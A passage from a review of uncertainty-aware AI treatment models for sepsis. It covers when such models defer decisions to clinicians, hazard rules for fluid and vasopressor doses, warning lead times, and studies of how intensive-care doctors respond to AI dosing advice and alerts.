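Neither MedCertAIn nor COMPOSER recommends treatment, so their results don't show whether abstaining would remove bad advice about fluids and vasopressors. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how a clinician should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one, a difficulty that a treatment model would share. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by cause, so that many missing values, for example, might prompt an order for more laboratory tests. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version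 of COMPOSER in which a risk score in the uncertain range triggers a further check. This check uses a language model to assess sepsis alongside conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure or a pulmonary embolism.

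## Deciding when to hand the decision to a clinician

An alarm triggered by a high uncertainty score may sound hours after the harmful decision. Suppose a woman in mild shock needs norepinephrine at 08:00, but the model recommends leaving her doses unchanged. Mild shock is common in the training data, so the score stays low. By noon she is in severe shock, which is rarer in the data, and the score rises, but the clinician who takes over then has a sicker patient and fewer treatment options.

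Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that a wrong dose is easy to correct an hour later if the patient is stable, but can do irreversible harm if the patient is critically ill. Their score is highest, on average, close to death, when correction is least likely to work. A rule for when the model should defer, withholding its recommendation and leaving the decision to a clinician, therefore has to account for how the patient's condition may change.

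### Comparing a handover now with one later

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes Sequential Learning-to-Defer, a rule for deciding when to hand a treatment decision to a clinician. It is meant for a hospital that receives a finished model and may not be allowed to retrain it. The hospital uses its own records to estimate how its clinicians treat patients and how patients respond to each treatment at each point in the stay.

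At every time step, the rule compares two plans. In one, the model chooses the current treatment, and in the other, a clinician does. Under both plans, the rule decides again at each later step who should choose, so the comparison is between deferring now and waiting one more step. The rule hands over if

P( V_model now < V_clinician now − c ) > τ

V is the expected total reward of a plan, and c is the penalty for using a clinician's time, in the same units as the reward. P is the probability that the clinician's plan is better by more than c, and τ is the threshold that P must exceed.

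The probability P comes from uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. The method draws many versions of the patient's responses, all plausible given the records, and calculates both values in each. P is the share of versions in which the clinician's plan has the higher value by more than c. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, because the value of a choice at 08:00 depends on who will decide at noon.

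For the woman in mild shock, take survival in percent as the value, with these invented figures:

| Situation | If the model decides | If the clinician decides |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00, mild shock: risk of severe shock by noon | 50% | 20% |
| Noon, stable: chance of survival | 90% | 90% |
| Noon, severe shock: chance of survival | 40% | 60% |

Let c be 5 percentage points. At noon, a clinician adds nothing if she is stable, so the model keeps the decision and her chance of survival is 90 percent. If she is in severe shock, a clinician adds 20 points, so the rule hands over and her chance is 60 percent. The two plans at 08:00 are then worth

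model now: 0.5 · 90 + 0.5 · 60 = 75

clinician now: 0.8 · 90 + 0.2 · 60 = 84

The clinician's plan is better by 9 points, which is more than c, so the rule hands over at 08:00. A rule that waited for severe shock would leave her at 75 percent. (In Joshi and colleagues' equations, c applies only to the handover under consideration, so these totals don't include the cost of another one at noon.)

Accounting for the option to hand over later also prevents unnecessary handovers. If the model had to decide at noon whatever happened, the plans would be worth 65 and 80, a difference of 15 points. With c at 10, a rule that ignored the option to hand over at noon would hand over at 08:00. Under the full rule, which includes that option, the difference is only 9 points, so the model waits.

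These figures are a single best estimate. If only the risks of severe shock are uncertain, the clinician's advantage at 08:00 is 30 points times the difference between the two risks, so it exceeds 5 points when the risks differ by more than about 17 percentage points. If the difference is that large in 8 of 10 plausible versions, P is 0.8, and under the rule the clinician decides whenever τ is below 0.8.

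The threshold τ determines how uncertainty affects the decision. When the records contain very little evidence about how patients respond, P tends towards 0.5. A τ of 0.3 then leads to a handover, while a τ of 0.7 leaves the decision with the model. A hospital that wants this uncertainty to trigger a handover therefore has to set τ below 0.5. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller c in critical care than in chronic illness, so that the rule defers more readily. The value of c should also depend on the length of the time step, since a one-hour delay usually does less harm than a four-hour delay.

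### Tests of the rule outside intensive care

Joshi and colleagues tested the rule on an artificial problem, simulated diabetes and HIV records, but not on intensive-care data. Higher values are better, and the scales differ between rows:

| Test | Model alone | Clinician's policy alone | With the deferral rule | Steps handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.03 | 51% |
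| Simulated diabetes | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV, possible drug resistance | 5.84 | 14.12 | 14.79 | 34% |
| HIV, different virus subtype | 3.29 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 46% |

The artificial problem has eight states and 15 steps. One state has a reward of −5 and the others have a reward of 1. In three states that look harmless, the model often makes choices that lead to the bad one. The better choice also changes partway through the 15 steps. With c at zero, the rule handed the decision to a clinician in those three earlier states, while a version that considered only the next reward did so only in the bad state.

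The researchers simulated 10 adolescents with diabetes for 24 hours and gradually changed each one's physiology into another patient's, so that a model trained on the original patient became less suitable. The HIV data came from 32,960 patients with an average of 14 years of records each, divided into steps of four to six months. In the drug-resistance test, the rule's advantage over the clinician's policy alone was within the margin of error.

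Unlike the new rule, two earlier methods, by Mozannar and Sontag and by Madras and colleagues, evaluate each step separately by its immediate outcome. In the drug-resistance test, they scored 3.82 and 3.33, worse than never deferring. But in simulated diabetes, a version of the new rule that considered only the next reward scored 36.82, almost as much as the full rule. Looking ahead adds little when a treatment's effects appear quickly. Sepsis probably falls in between, since a vasopressor changes blood pressure within minutes but the harm from excess fluid can take days to appear.

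Accounting for uncertainty about patients' responses made a large difference in the HIV data but little in the artificial problem. When the researchers used a single version of those responses instead of many, the score in the HIV drug-resistance test fell from 14.79 to 9.31. In one example each from the artificial problem and the diabetes simulation, epistemic uncertainty was only about 1 percent of the total uncertainty about the outcome at the first handover. The rule can therefore hand over a decision because the clinician is predicted to do better, even when epistemic uncertainty is too low to trigger an alarm.

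No clinicians took part in these tests. In the diabetes simulation, the "clinician" was another computer policy, trained on the changing physiology. The HIV tests used treatments from guidelines or clinical collaborators in place of a clinician's decisions. Joshi and colleagues assume that the expert does better than the model in some situations, and warn that handing over to a biased expert can produce biased decisions.

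In sepsis, it is plausible that clinicians would decide better than the model in the cases handed to them, because at the bedside they may know things the record omits. But where the model is weak because few similar patients exist, the clinician may never have seen such a patient either.

The rule would also need a lot of data, because Joshi and colleagues estimate patients' responses separately at every time step. One version of the AI Clinician has 752 states and 25 treatments, which would give 338,400 combinations over 18 time steps. SAFER's larger cohort has fewer than 300,000 recorded steps, so a sepsis version of the rule would have to share information between time steps.

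A deferral rule that runs every few hours can also switch back and forth, recommending a dose at 08:00, deferring to the clinician at noon and recommending a dose again at 16:00. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that listens to medical conversations and decides when to offer a diagnosis. Training rewards the system for making a correct first diagnosis, making it early and staying correct afterwards. On 60 transcribed emergency simulations, the first diagnosis was correct in 76.7 percent of cases. From then on, 16.4 percent of the system's outputs failed to give the correct diagnosis. The system could be trained this way because the conversations had a known diagnosis, but the right dose in sepsis is usually unknown.

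### Adjusting or narrowing the recommendation

Uncertainty can also change what the model recommends without handing over the whole decision. The preference score in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, given earlier, does this by subtracting λ times the models' disagreement, u, from a weighted mix of expected value, softmax(Q), and clinicians' habits, G. With equal weights (β at 0.5), it might score three treatments as follows:

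| Treatment | softmax(Q) | G | u | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| No change | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Vasopressor | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The penalty changes the system's recommendation from the vasopressor to fluid, which clinicians give more often and on which the models agree more. But if u were 0.6 for all three treatments, the vasopressor would again score highest, at 0.28, and the clinician would see an ordinary recommendation. POLAR's penalty has the same weakness. One remedy would be to add handover as an option with a fixed score of, say, 0.30. The system would then still recommend fluid in the table's case, but would hand over the decision if u were 0.6 for all three treatments.

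For stable patients, the score mostly follows clinicians' habits because softmax(Q) is nearly equal for all treatments. The expected values are calculated assuming the best treatment from the next hour onwards, so the choice made in a single hour hardly changes them. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest replacing G with a clinician's own opinion when one is available.

A more recent system, described in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), also combines clinicians' habits with expected value when it makes a recommendation. A language model proposes dose combinations that clinicians would plausibly give, from the usual 25, and a second model picks the one with the highest estimated long-term value.

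Another option is to show every treatment that might be best. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) proposed sets of near-optimal treatments for reinforcement learning. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple method for single decisions. The method calculates a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome and finds the highest lower limit. It then keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least that high.

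Suppose the intervals for survival are 70 to 80 percent with fluid, 66 to 78 percent with norepinephrine, and 50 to 64 percent with no change. The system drops no change because its upper limit is below 70, the highest lower limit, and shows the clinician fluid and norepinephrine. This result would suit the woman with pneumonia from the earlier example, whose many precedents were evenly split. If she has a transplanted heart and only four precedents, the intervals might be 30 to 95, 25 to 95 and 20 to 90 percent. The system would then keep all three treatments, which amounts to full deferral.

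If the intervals are valid, the set contains at least one best treatment with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It can also contain poor treatments, so a system could meet the guarantee by listing every treatment for every patient. In simulations with four treatments, the sets averaged 1.62 treatments with one way of calculating the intervals and 2.64 with another. Both included a best treatment at least 97 percent of the time. The method also assumes two conditions that sepsis records often fail to meet: the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and every treatment had some chance of being given to every kind of patient.

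Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied the method to deciding whether to give massive blood transfusions after accidents. They trained it on 32,480 patients and tested it on 6,679 others, and it handed the decision to clinicians for 15 percent of the second group. Estimated survival under every version they tried was close to survival under clinicians' actual decisions, so the test doesn't show that the method would save lives.

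*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can abstain when the data support conflicting rules for giving a single yes-or-no treatment. The method uses half the data to find the rule that performs best and others that perform almost as well. For each of these other rules, it creates a version of the system that can abstain wherever that rule and the best one differ. It then uses the other half of the data to choose which version to use.

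They give abstention a value equal to the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p. They then prove that, with high probability, the system falls short of the best available rule by no more than roughly

(d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / (p · n · κ²)

Here n is the number of patients, d measures how complicated the rules may be, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and κ is the smallest probability with which any kind of patient received either treatment. If κ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound becomes 100 times larger, and offsetting that would take more than 100 times as many patients. The guarantee is therefore weakest where clinicians almost always gave the same treatment.

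The bonus also affects which patients the system hands over. If the treatment effects were known exactly, abstaining would be worthwhile only when the two outcomes differ by less than 2p. With p at 2 percentage points of survival, the system would hand over patients for whom the choice changes the chance of survival by less than 4 points. These are close calls, whereas Sequential Learning-to-Defer is meant to find decisions in which a clinician would do better. The guarantee also assumes the bonus, so it doesn't show that clinicians would achieve it.

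### Fixed rules for dangerous doses

All these methods can miss an error that the model learned from its training data. For example, a model may learn from comfort-care records to stop vasopressors in severe shock, and recommend this with high confidence. A fixed rule on the dose can catch this because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, worked with clinical experts to define four such hazards for the AI Clinician. They counted how often clinicians had taken each hazardous decision in 984,269 recorded steps from MIMIC-III:

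| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Steps with this condition | Clinicians took the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Pressure of 55 mmHg or less, and central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
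| Pressure of 75 mmHg or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, and central venous pressure of 15 mmHg or more | Highest fluid dose (over 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 37% |

Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid. Overall, clinicians made hazardous decisions in 21,489 steps, and the AI Clinician recommended them in 20,079 steps. Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced its number to 18,929.

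Even after training against these hazards, the model recommended them in 1.9 percent of steps. At that rate, a unit with 20 beds and a recommendation every four hours would get about two hazardous recommendations a day. A check that blocked any recommendation matching one of the rules would stop all of them without measuring uncertainty.

However, some of the blocked recommendations would be reasonable. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores, perhaps because those patients were otherwise well. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. Some dying patients remained in the data, although the researchers had tried to exclude those with limits on care. The four rules cover only a few dangers. Festor and colleagues note that they don't cover giving fluid to patients with heart failure, for example.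 The rules for low blood pressure apply only once the pressure has fallen, so they can block a harmful dose but can't give an early warning. Festor and colleagues suggest combining such rules with the model's own uncertainty.

### How much of the warning time is usable

A warning is useful only if the treatment can still work by the time it takes effect:

usable lead time = W − (data entry + computation + response + drug effect)

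W is the time from the change in the patient that should trigger the warning to the last moment at which a different treatment could help. Data entry includes waiting for the time step to end and for laboratory results to reach the record. Response is the time a clinician takes to see the warning, assess the patient and change the treatment.

In the following example, W is six hours and the delays are invented but plausible:

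| Delay | Four-hour steps | One-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the time step to end | 2 h | 30 min |
| Laboratory work and data entry | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Computation | 5 min | 5 min |
| Clinician's response | 30 min | 30 min |
| Time for the treatment to work | 30 min | 30 min |
| Usable lead time | 1 h 25 min | 2 h 55 min |

If the change happens just after a four-hour step begins, the wait is four hours instead of two, and the warning arrives 35 minutes too late. DistDeD's 10-hour gain in warning time was measured on completed records and doesn't account for any of these delays.

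Retrospective studies can easily overlook that a live system must wait for a time step to end before scoring it. A step that covers 08:00 to noon contains measurements taken as late as noon, so a study that dates the score to 08:00 overstates the warning time by four hours. The same problem arises if a database dates a lactate result to when a nurse drew the blood, because nobody knew the result yet.

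Shorter steps help only if new data arrive. Nanayakkara and colleagues use one-hour steps, but their patients had laboratory tests only about every 12 hours. Between tests, blood pressure and heart rate can change the uncertainty score, but a failing kidney may not show up until the next blood sample. If a change is visible only in the blood, the wait for a sample averages six hours, which would use up all of W in the example. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes further delays in taking samples, processing them and interpreting the results.

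A delay of a few hours can matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites an association between each hour's delay in sepsis treatment and a 4 percent increase in mortality. That figure is for starting treatment, and it is less clear how much harm an hour's delay does when a patient is already on fluid and vasopressors and only the dose is wrong.

### Whether clinicians have already acted

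A warning can also come before the event but after the clinician already suspects it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked the Epic Sepsis Model for this problem. The model is a widely used program that estimates the risk of sepsis. They studied 77,582 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

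| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model was no better than chance, and a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other. Much of its apparent accuracy came from predictions made after someone had begun to suspect sepsis. Earlier predictions also draw on fewer test results, so losing clues from clinicians' orders may not explain the whole drop. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the same version's alerts in two emergency departments had a median lead time of zero minutes.

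The updated version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in real time on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The old version's near-chance result therefore does not reflect an inherent limit of such models.

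Lead times varied between hospitals. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 hours before clinicians' first orders in one health system and 7.1 hours before in another. In a third system, the median was 3.4 hours, but at least a quarter of the correct alerts came no earlier than those orders. Only 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged at this threshold developed sepsis.

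These AUCs use each patient's highest score before sepsis, but a clinician has to respond to the current score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model both ways in 31,951 admissions. The AUC was 0.86 using one score per patient and 0.62 using every prediction. An uncertainty score that a model recalculates every hour could show a similar gap.

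The choice of which event to predict matters too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the usual definition of sepsis. A model that predicted four hours ahead that a patient would meet this definition would still, on average, be three hours later than these clinicians.

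For a treatment-recommendation model, the comparable test would use the time when clinicians changed treatment, such as by starting a vasopressor, doubling its dose or ordering a heart ultrasound. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Nanayakkara and colleagues report whether their uncertainty scores rose before such changes. Both models' scores could indirectly reflect clinicians' concern. SAFER uses clinical notes, where a doctor may already have written that the patient is getting worse, and the ensemble's estimates of the circulation depend partly on previous treatments. Researchers could cut off each record just before the first change in treatment and check whether the score had already risen. They would also need to compare patients who were equally ill at that point, because clinicians tend to change treatment when a patient gets sicker.

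## What clinicians do with a warning

No published study appears to have shown clinicians trajectory-level uncertainty, meaning how a treatment-recommendation model's uncertainty score changes over a patient's stay. So nobody knows whether a rising score would change how they treat a patient, or whether that change would be an improvement. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which intensive-care doctors received AI dosing advice, studies that displayed uncertainty in other tasks, and sepsis alerts that hospitals already use.

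### A graph of uncertainty for sepsis diagnosis

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest system, a prototype called SepsisLab. It helps with diagnosis by predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours, but it doesn't recommend treatment. It graphs the risk over time, with a range around the line to show uncertainty, and lists the laboratory tests that would narrow the range most.

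SepsisLab's uncertainty comes from missing measurements. The program fills in the missing values many times with plausible numbers and measures how much the predicted risk varies. For each missing test, it then simulates 500 possible results and calculates how much uncertainty would remain on average. If the predicted risk had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a lactate result would reduce that to 8 but a white-cell count only to 17, the program would rank lactate first. On MIMIC-III data, the underlying model had an AUC of 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6 percent that the program selected.

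Six clinicians tried the prototype, and all liked the graph and the suggested tests. An intensive-care nurse said the suggestions would be "more realistic as a flag than the sepsis alert" her hospital used, because they gave her information. One clinician warned against showing too much information at once. But the design was based on interviews with these same six people, they saw only ten patients' records, and the researchers did not measure their decisions.

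A treatment model could suggest tests in the same way, but only tests whose results it already takes as inputs. It would not suggest doing a heart ultrasound or checking whether the patient has refused dialysis, which may be what the doctor most needs to know.

### How intensive-care doctors respond to dosing advice

Doctors take AI dosing advice into account. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each on a computer. For each patient, the doctors saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a chart of the measurements that had influenced it most.

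When doctors saw the AI recommendation, the fluid dose they chose differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from the dose chosen without extra information, and the vasopressor dose differed by 0.05 µg/kg/min. Adding the chart made little difference (85 ml an hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min). Seeing the other doctors' doses was associated with a shift of 70 ml an hour in the fluid dose, which was not statistically significant. Because these figures count changes in either direction, chance alone would produce some shift. They also measure influence rather than improvement, since nobody knew the right dose. The recommendations came with no indication of uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have weakened their influence.

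A simulation better shows whether doctors notice dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians examined a mannequin in a mock ward, read the patient's chart and prescribed doses for the next hour. They then saw a recommendation that the researchers had invented and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. Each physician saw six patients, four with safe recommendations and two with unsafe ones (extreme overdoses or underdoses).

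The physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. If requests for a senior opinion also count as catching the error, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 percent, which leaves about 6 of the 76 that physicians neither stopped nor asked for help with. The safe recommendations they stopped, about 44, made up roughly 40 percent of everything they stopped. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme. A dose that is wrong only because of an unusual feature of the patient would be harder to spot, which is the kind of error an uncertainty score is supposed to reveal.

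Unsafe advice made physicians more likely to want a second opinion. They asked for one in 40 percent of cases before seeing any recommendation, 57 percent after an unsafe recommendation and 36 percent after a safe one. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70 percent compared with 28 percent). In half of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe advice they had at first stopped.

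*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses the usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses, which came from 19 physicians, half of the total. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations on average compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase went to the recommendation. The four explanations beside it each received 94 fixations on average in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. In the full simulation study, Festor and colleagues found that physicians did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice either. So a doctor may notice that a dose looks odd without investigating why. A warning meant to send the doctor back to the patient probably needs to include an explicit instruction to do so.

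The simulation asked for one decision per patient, whereas an uncertainty score changes over many decisions. Festor and colleagues explain that several decision points would have created too many scenarios to compare. This may be one reason nobody has tested how clinicians respond to a rising score.

### Accepting part of the advice

The experiments above recorded what doctors prescribed but little about how they decided. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while they decided how to treat four real patient cases from MIMIC-IV. They had no AI advice for one patient and recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician for the other three. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

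Seven participants ignored the advice throughout. Twelve adopted part of it or modified it, for instance by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by agreeing with both and delaying one. Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it, depending on their own confidence, and two accepted some part of every recommendation. Participants' choices matched the model's on both drugs 42 percent of the time when they saw its advice and 33 percent when they did not.

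Participants who negotiated were more willing to accept a surprising recommendation if the patient seemed stable than if the patient was getting worse. An alarm that sounds when a patient deteriorates may therefore warn doctors against advice they were already inclined to reject. But participants seldom adjusted their trust in the model to the type of patient. Someone who trusted it for ordinary pneumonia would probably also trust it for a heart transplant patient, so a warning could be useful in the transplant case.

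One version of the display came close to showing uncertainty. It ranked five treatments by their estimated value and coloured each one by how often clinicians had given it to similar patients, which also roughly indicated how much data each estimate was based on. One participant dropped a plan to restart vasopressors because few other clinicians had done so. Other participants objected that common practice could be wrong. Participants also rated cases with this display about one point harder on a seven-point scale than cases with no AI. They always saw this display last, so the researchers can't fully separate its effect from that of practice or fatigue.

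Poor advice may even be useful. In the experiment on complex sepsis described earlier, Sivaraman and colleagues tested three types of AI advice on 228 American critical-care physicians, who each made six decisions. With simple recommendations, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 56 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent if they had followed every recommendation. With a less prescriptive type of advice, they chose one only 43 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that a questionable recommendation made physicians reconsider their own assessment. If so, withholding uncertain recommendations could remove a useful prompt.

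### When the system declines to answer

The strongest evidence on withholding advice suggests a different danger. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each cause has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions per patient.

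Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, half saw the AI's estimate for all three diseases. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of estimates likely to be wrong. Before starting, the second group had to tick a box confirming that this message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

The table covers only the decisions for which the AI was likely to be wrong:

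| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the estimate was withheld, clinicians no longer gave more unneeded treatments than they had without AI, but they still missed more needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the disease was absent, despite the box they had ticked. The remaining estimates on screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. Compared with no AI, the share of needed treatments missed rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

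A sepsis model could cause the same problem. If it recommends a fluid dose and leaves the vasopressor blank, a busy doctor might give the fluid and not think about the vasopressor. The study was an online survey about a different condition, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. The deferral was also much more accurate than any real uncertainty score, because the researchers knew the diagnoses and withheld every wrong estimate. Only about 11 percent of the withheld estimates were correct. A real uncertainty score would let some bad recommendations through and withhold more good ones.

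The wrong estimates lowered accuracy from 62 to 50 percent in this study, which is hard to reconcile with the sepsis experiment, where physicians did far better than the poor advice they were given. The sepsis participants were critical-care specialists weighing treatments with no single right answer, which may have made them more likely to question the advice. Neither study compared withholding a recommendation with showing it alongside a warning, which is the choice a designer faces.

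Showing the uncertainty in an AI's output has had mixed effects in other fields. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned shifts were less confident in their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence was unrelated to their performance, so the drop may have done no harm. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked outlines that an AI had drawn on scans. When uncertainty was shown, their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the average check took 39 seconds instead of 45. Uncertainty shown on a scan can direct the physician to the part of an outline that needs checking, whereas a single score for a septic patient doesn't indicate what to check.

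Clinicians may also want warnings whether or not the warnings help. Those interviewed for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* thought a model should warn them when not to trust it, and considered this necessary before the model was used. These opinions are weak evidence of benefit, because in both dosing studies with explanations, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to their behavior.

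### What sepsis alerts have achieved in hospitals

Among the sepsis warnings used in hospitals, the best-known failure is the original Epic Sepsis Model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) examined its scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the threshold studied, the model would have raised an alert in 18 percent of stays and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

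In the same study, the model flagged 183 patients whose clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of the sepsis cases. It flagged about 7,000 stays in total, so staff would have had to check 38 patients to find one of these. This is a better measure of burden than the false-alarm rate, because it does not count a flag as useful if doctors were already treating the patient. The equivalent for an uncertainty alarm would be the number of alarms per treatment decision that a clinician changed for the better.

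A validation study like this compares scores with diagnoses, so it can't show whether alerts help or harm patients. The six clinicians Zhang and colleagues interviewed had all worked with the Epic model and generally found it unhelpful. Some saw it as a competitor because it gave a conclusion without helping them reach their own. As Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, experts often complain that such systems flag patients who don't need attention or are already getting it.

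COMPOSER, the sepsis model that can decline to give a score, has better results. The study of its use compared the 705 days before the alert went live with the 145 days after, and covered 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments. In-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than the earlier trend predicted (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments was 5 percentage points higher.

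The rise in recommended treatments makes it plausible that the alert helped. But a before-and-after study can't rule out the effects of other changes during the same period, such as new staff, a training campaign or a different mix of infections, and five months is a short period. Even if the alert caused the whole benefit, the study did not separately test COMPOSER's ability to abstain, so it doesn't show that declining to predict saves lives.

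The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2024, gives stronger evidence because it was randomized. In the trial, 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia switched on an electronic sepsis alert in random order. Because the wards switched at different times, the researchers could separate the alert's effect from general trends. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alert (adjusted relative risk 0.85, 95 percent confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). However, the alert used a simple bedside score rather than AI, and the patients were on ordinary wards, where staff check on them less often than in intensive care.

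Alerts can also do harm. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in practice. In a randomized trial of the alert, published in 2021, patients did no better overall, and mortality was higher with the alert at the two non-teaching hospitals.

Unlike an uncertainty alarm, a sepsis alert points to a standard set of actions: take blood cultures, measure lactate, give antibiotics and start fluid. A patient whose uncertainty score rises on the second day in intensive care has usually had all of these already. The success of COMPOSER and the SCREEN alert is therefore only weak evidence that an uncertainty alarm would work.

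### What the message should say

A warning that the model is unsure doesn't tell a doctor what to do. The doctor may be just as unsure, for the same reasons, or may have doubled the norepinephrine ten minutes ago. Zhao argues that uncertainty should determine whether the system recommends a treatment, defers, collects more information, offers fewer options or calls in a person. The warning then has to make that step clear.

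What it should say depends on why the score is high. The wording below is a suggestion that nobody has tested:

| Likely cause | Possible message | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Few similar patients | "The training data contain only 4 similar patients. No dose is recommended. The patient may still need treatment." | Rely on bedside assessment and ask a colleague who has treated such patients |
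| Ambiguous treatment | "In 800 similar records, half the patients received fluid and half more norepinephrine. The records do not show which was better. The model has no heart ultrasound and no information on limits to care." | Get the missing information, then decide |
| Unknown | "The model's advice has become less reliable since 08:00. The cause is unclear. Check the latest measurements and reassess the patient." | Look for data errors, examine the patient and set a time to look again |

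The sentence next to the blank dose about a possible need for treatment is meant to prevent missed treatments like those in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. A tick-box explanation beforehand did not prevent them in that study, so this reminder may not be enough either. Training and experience with the system might help more.

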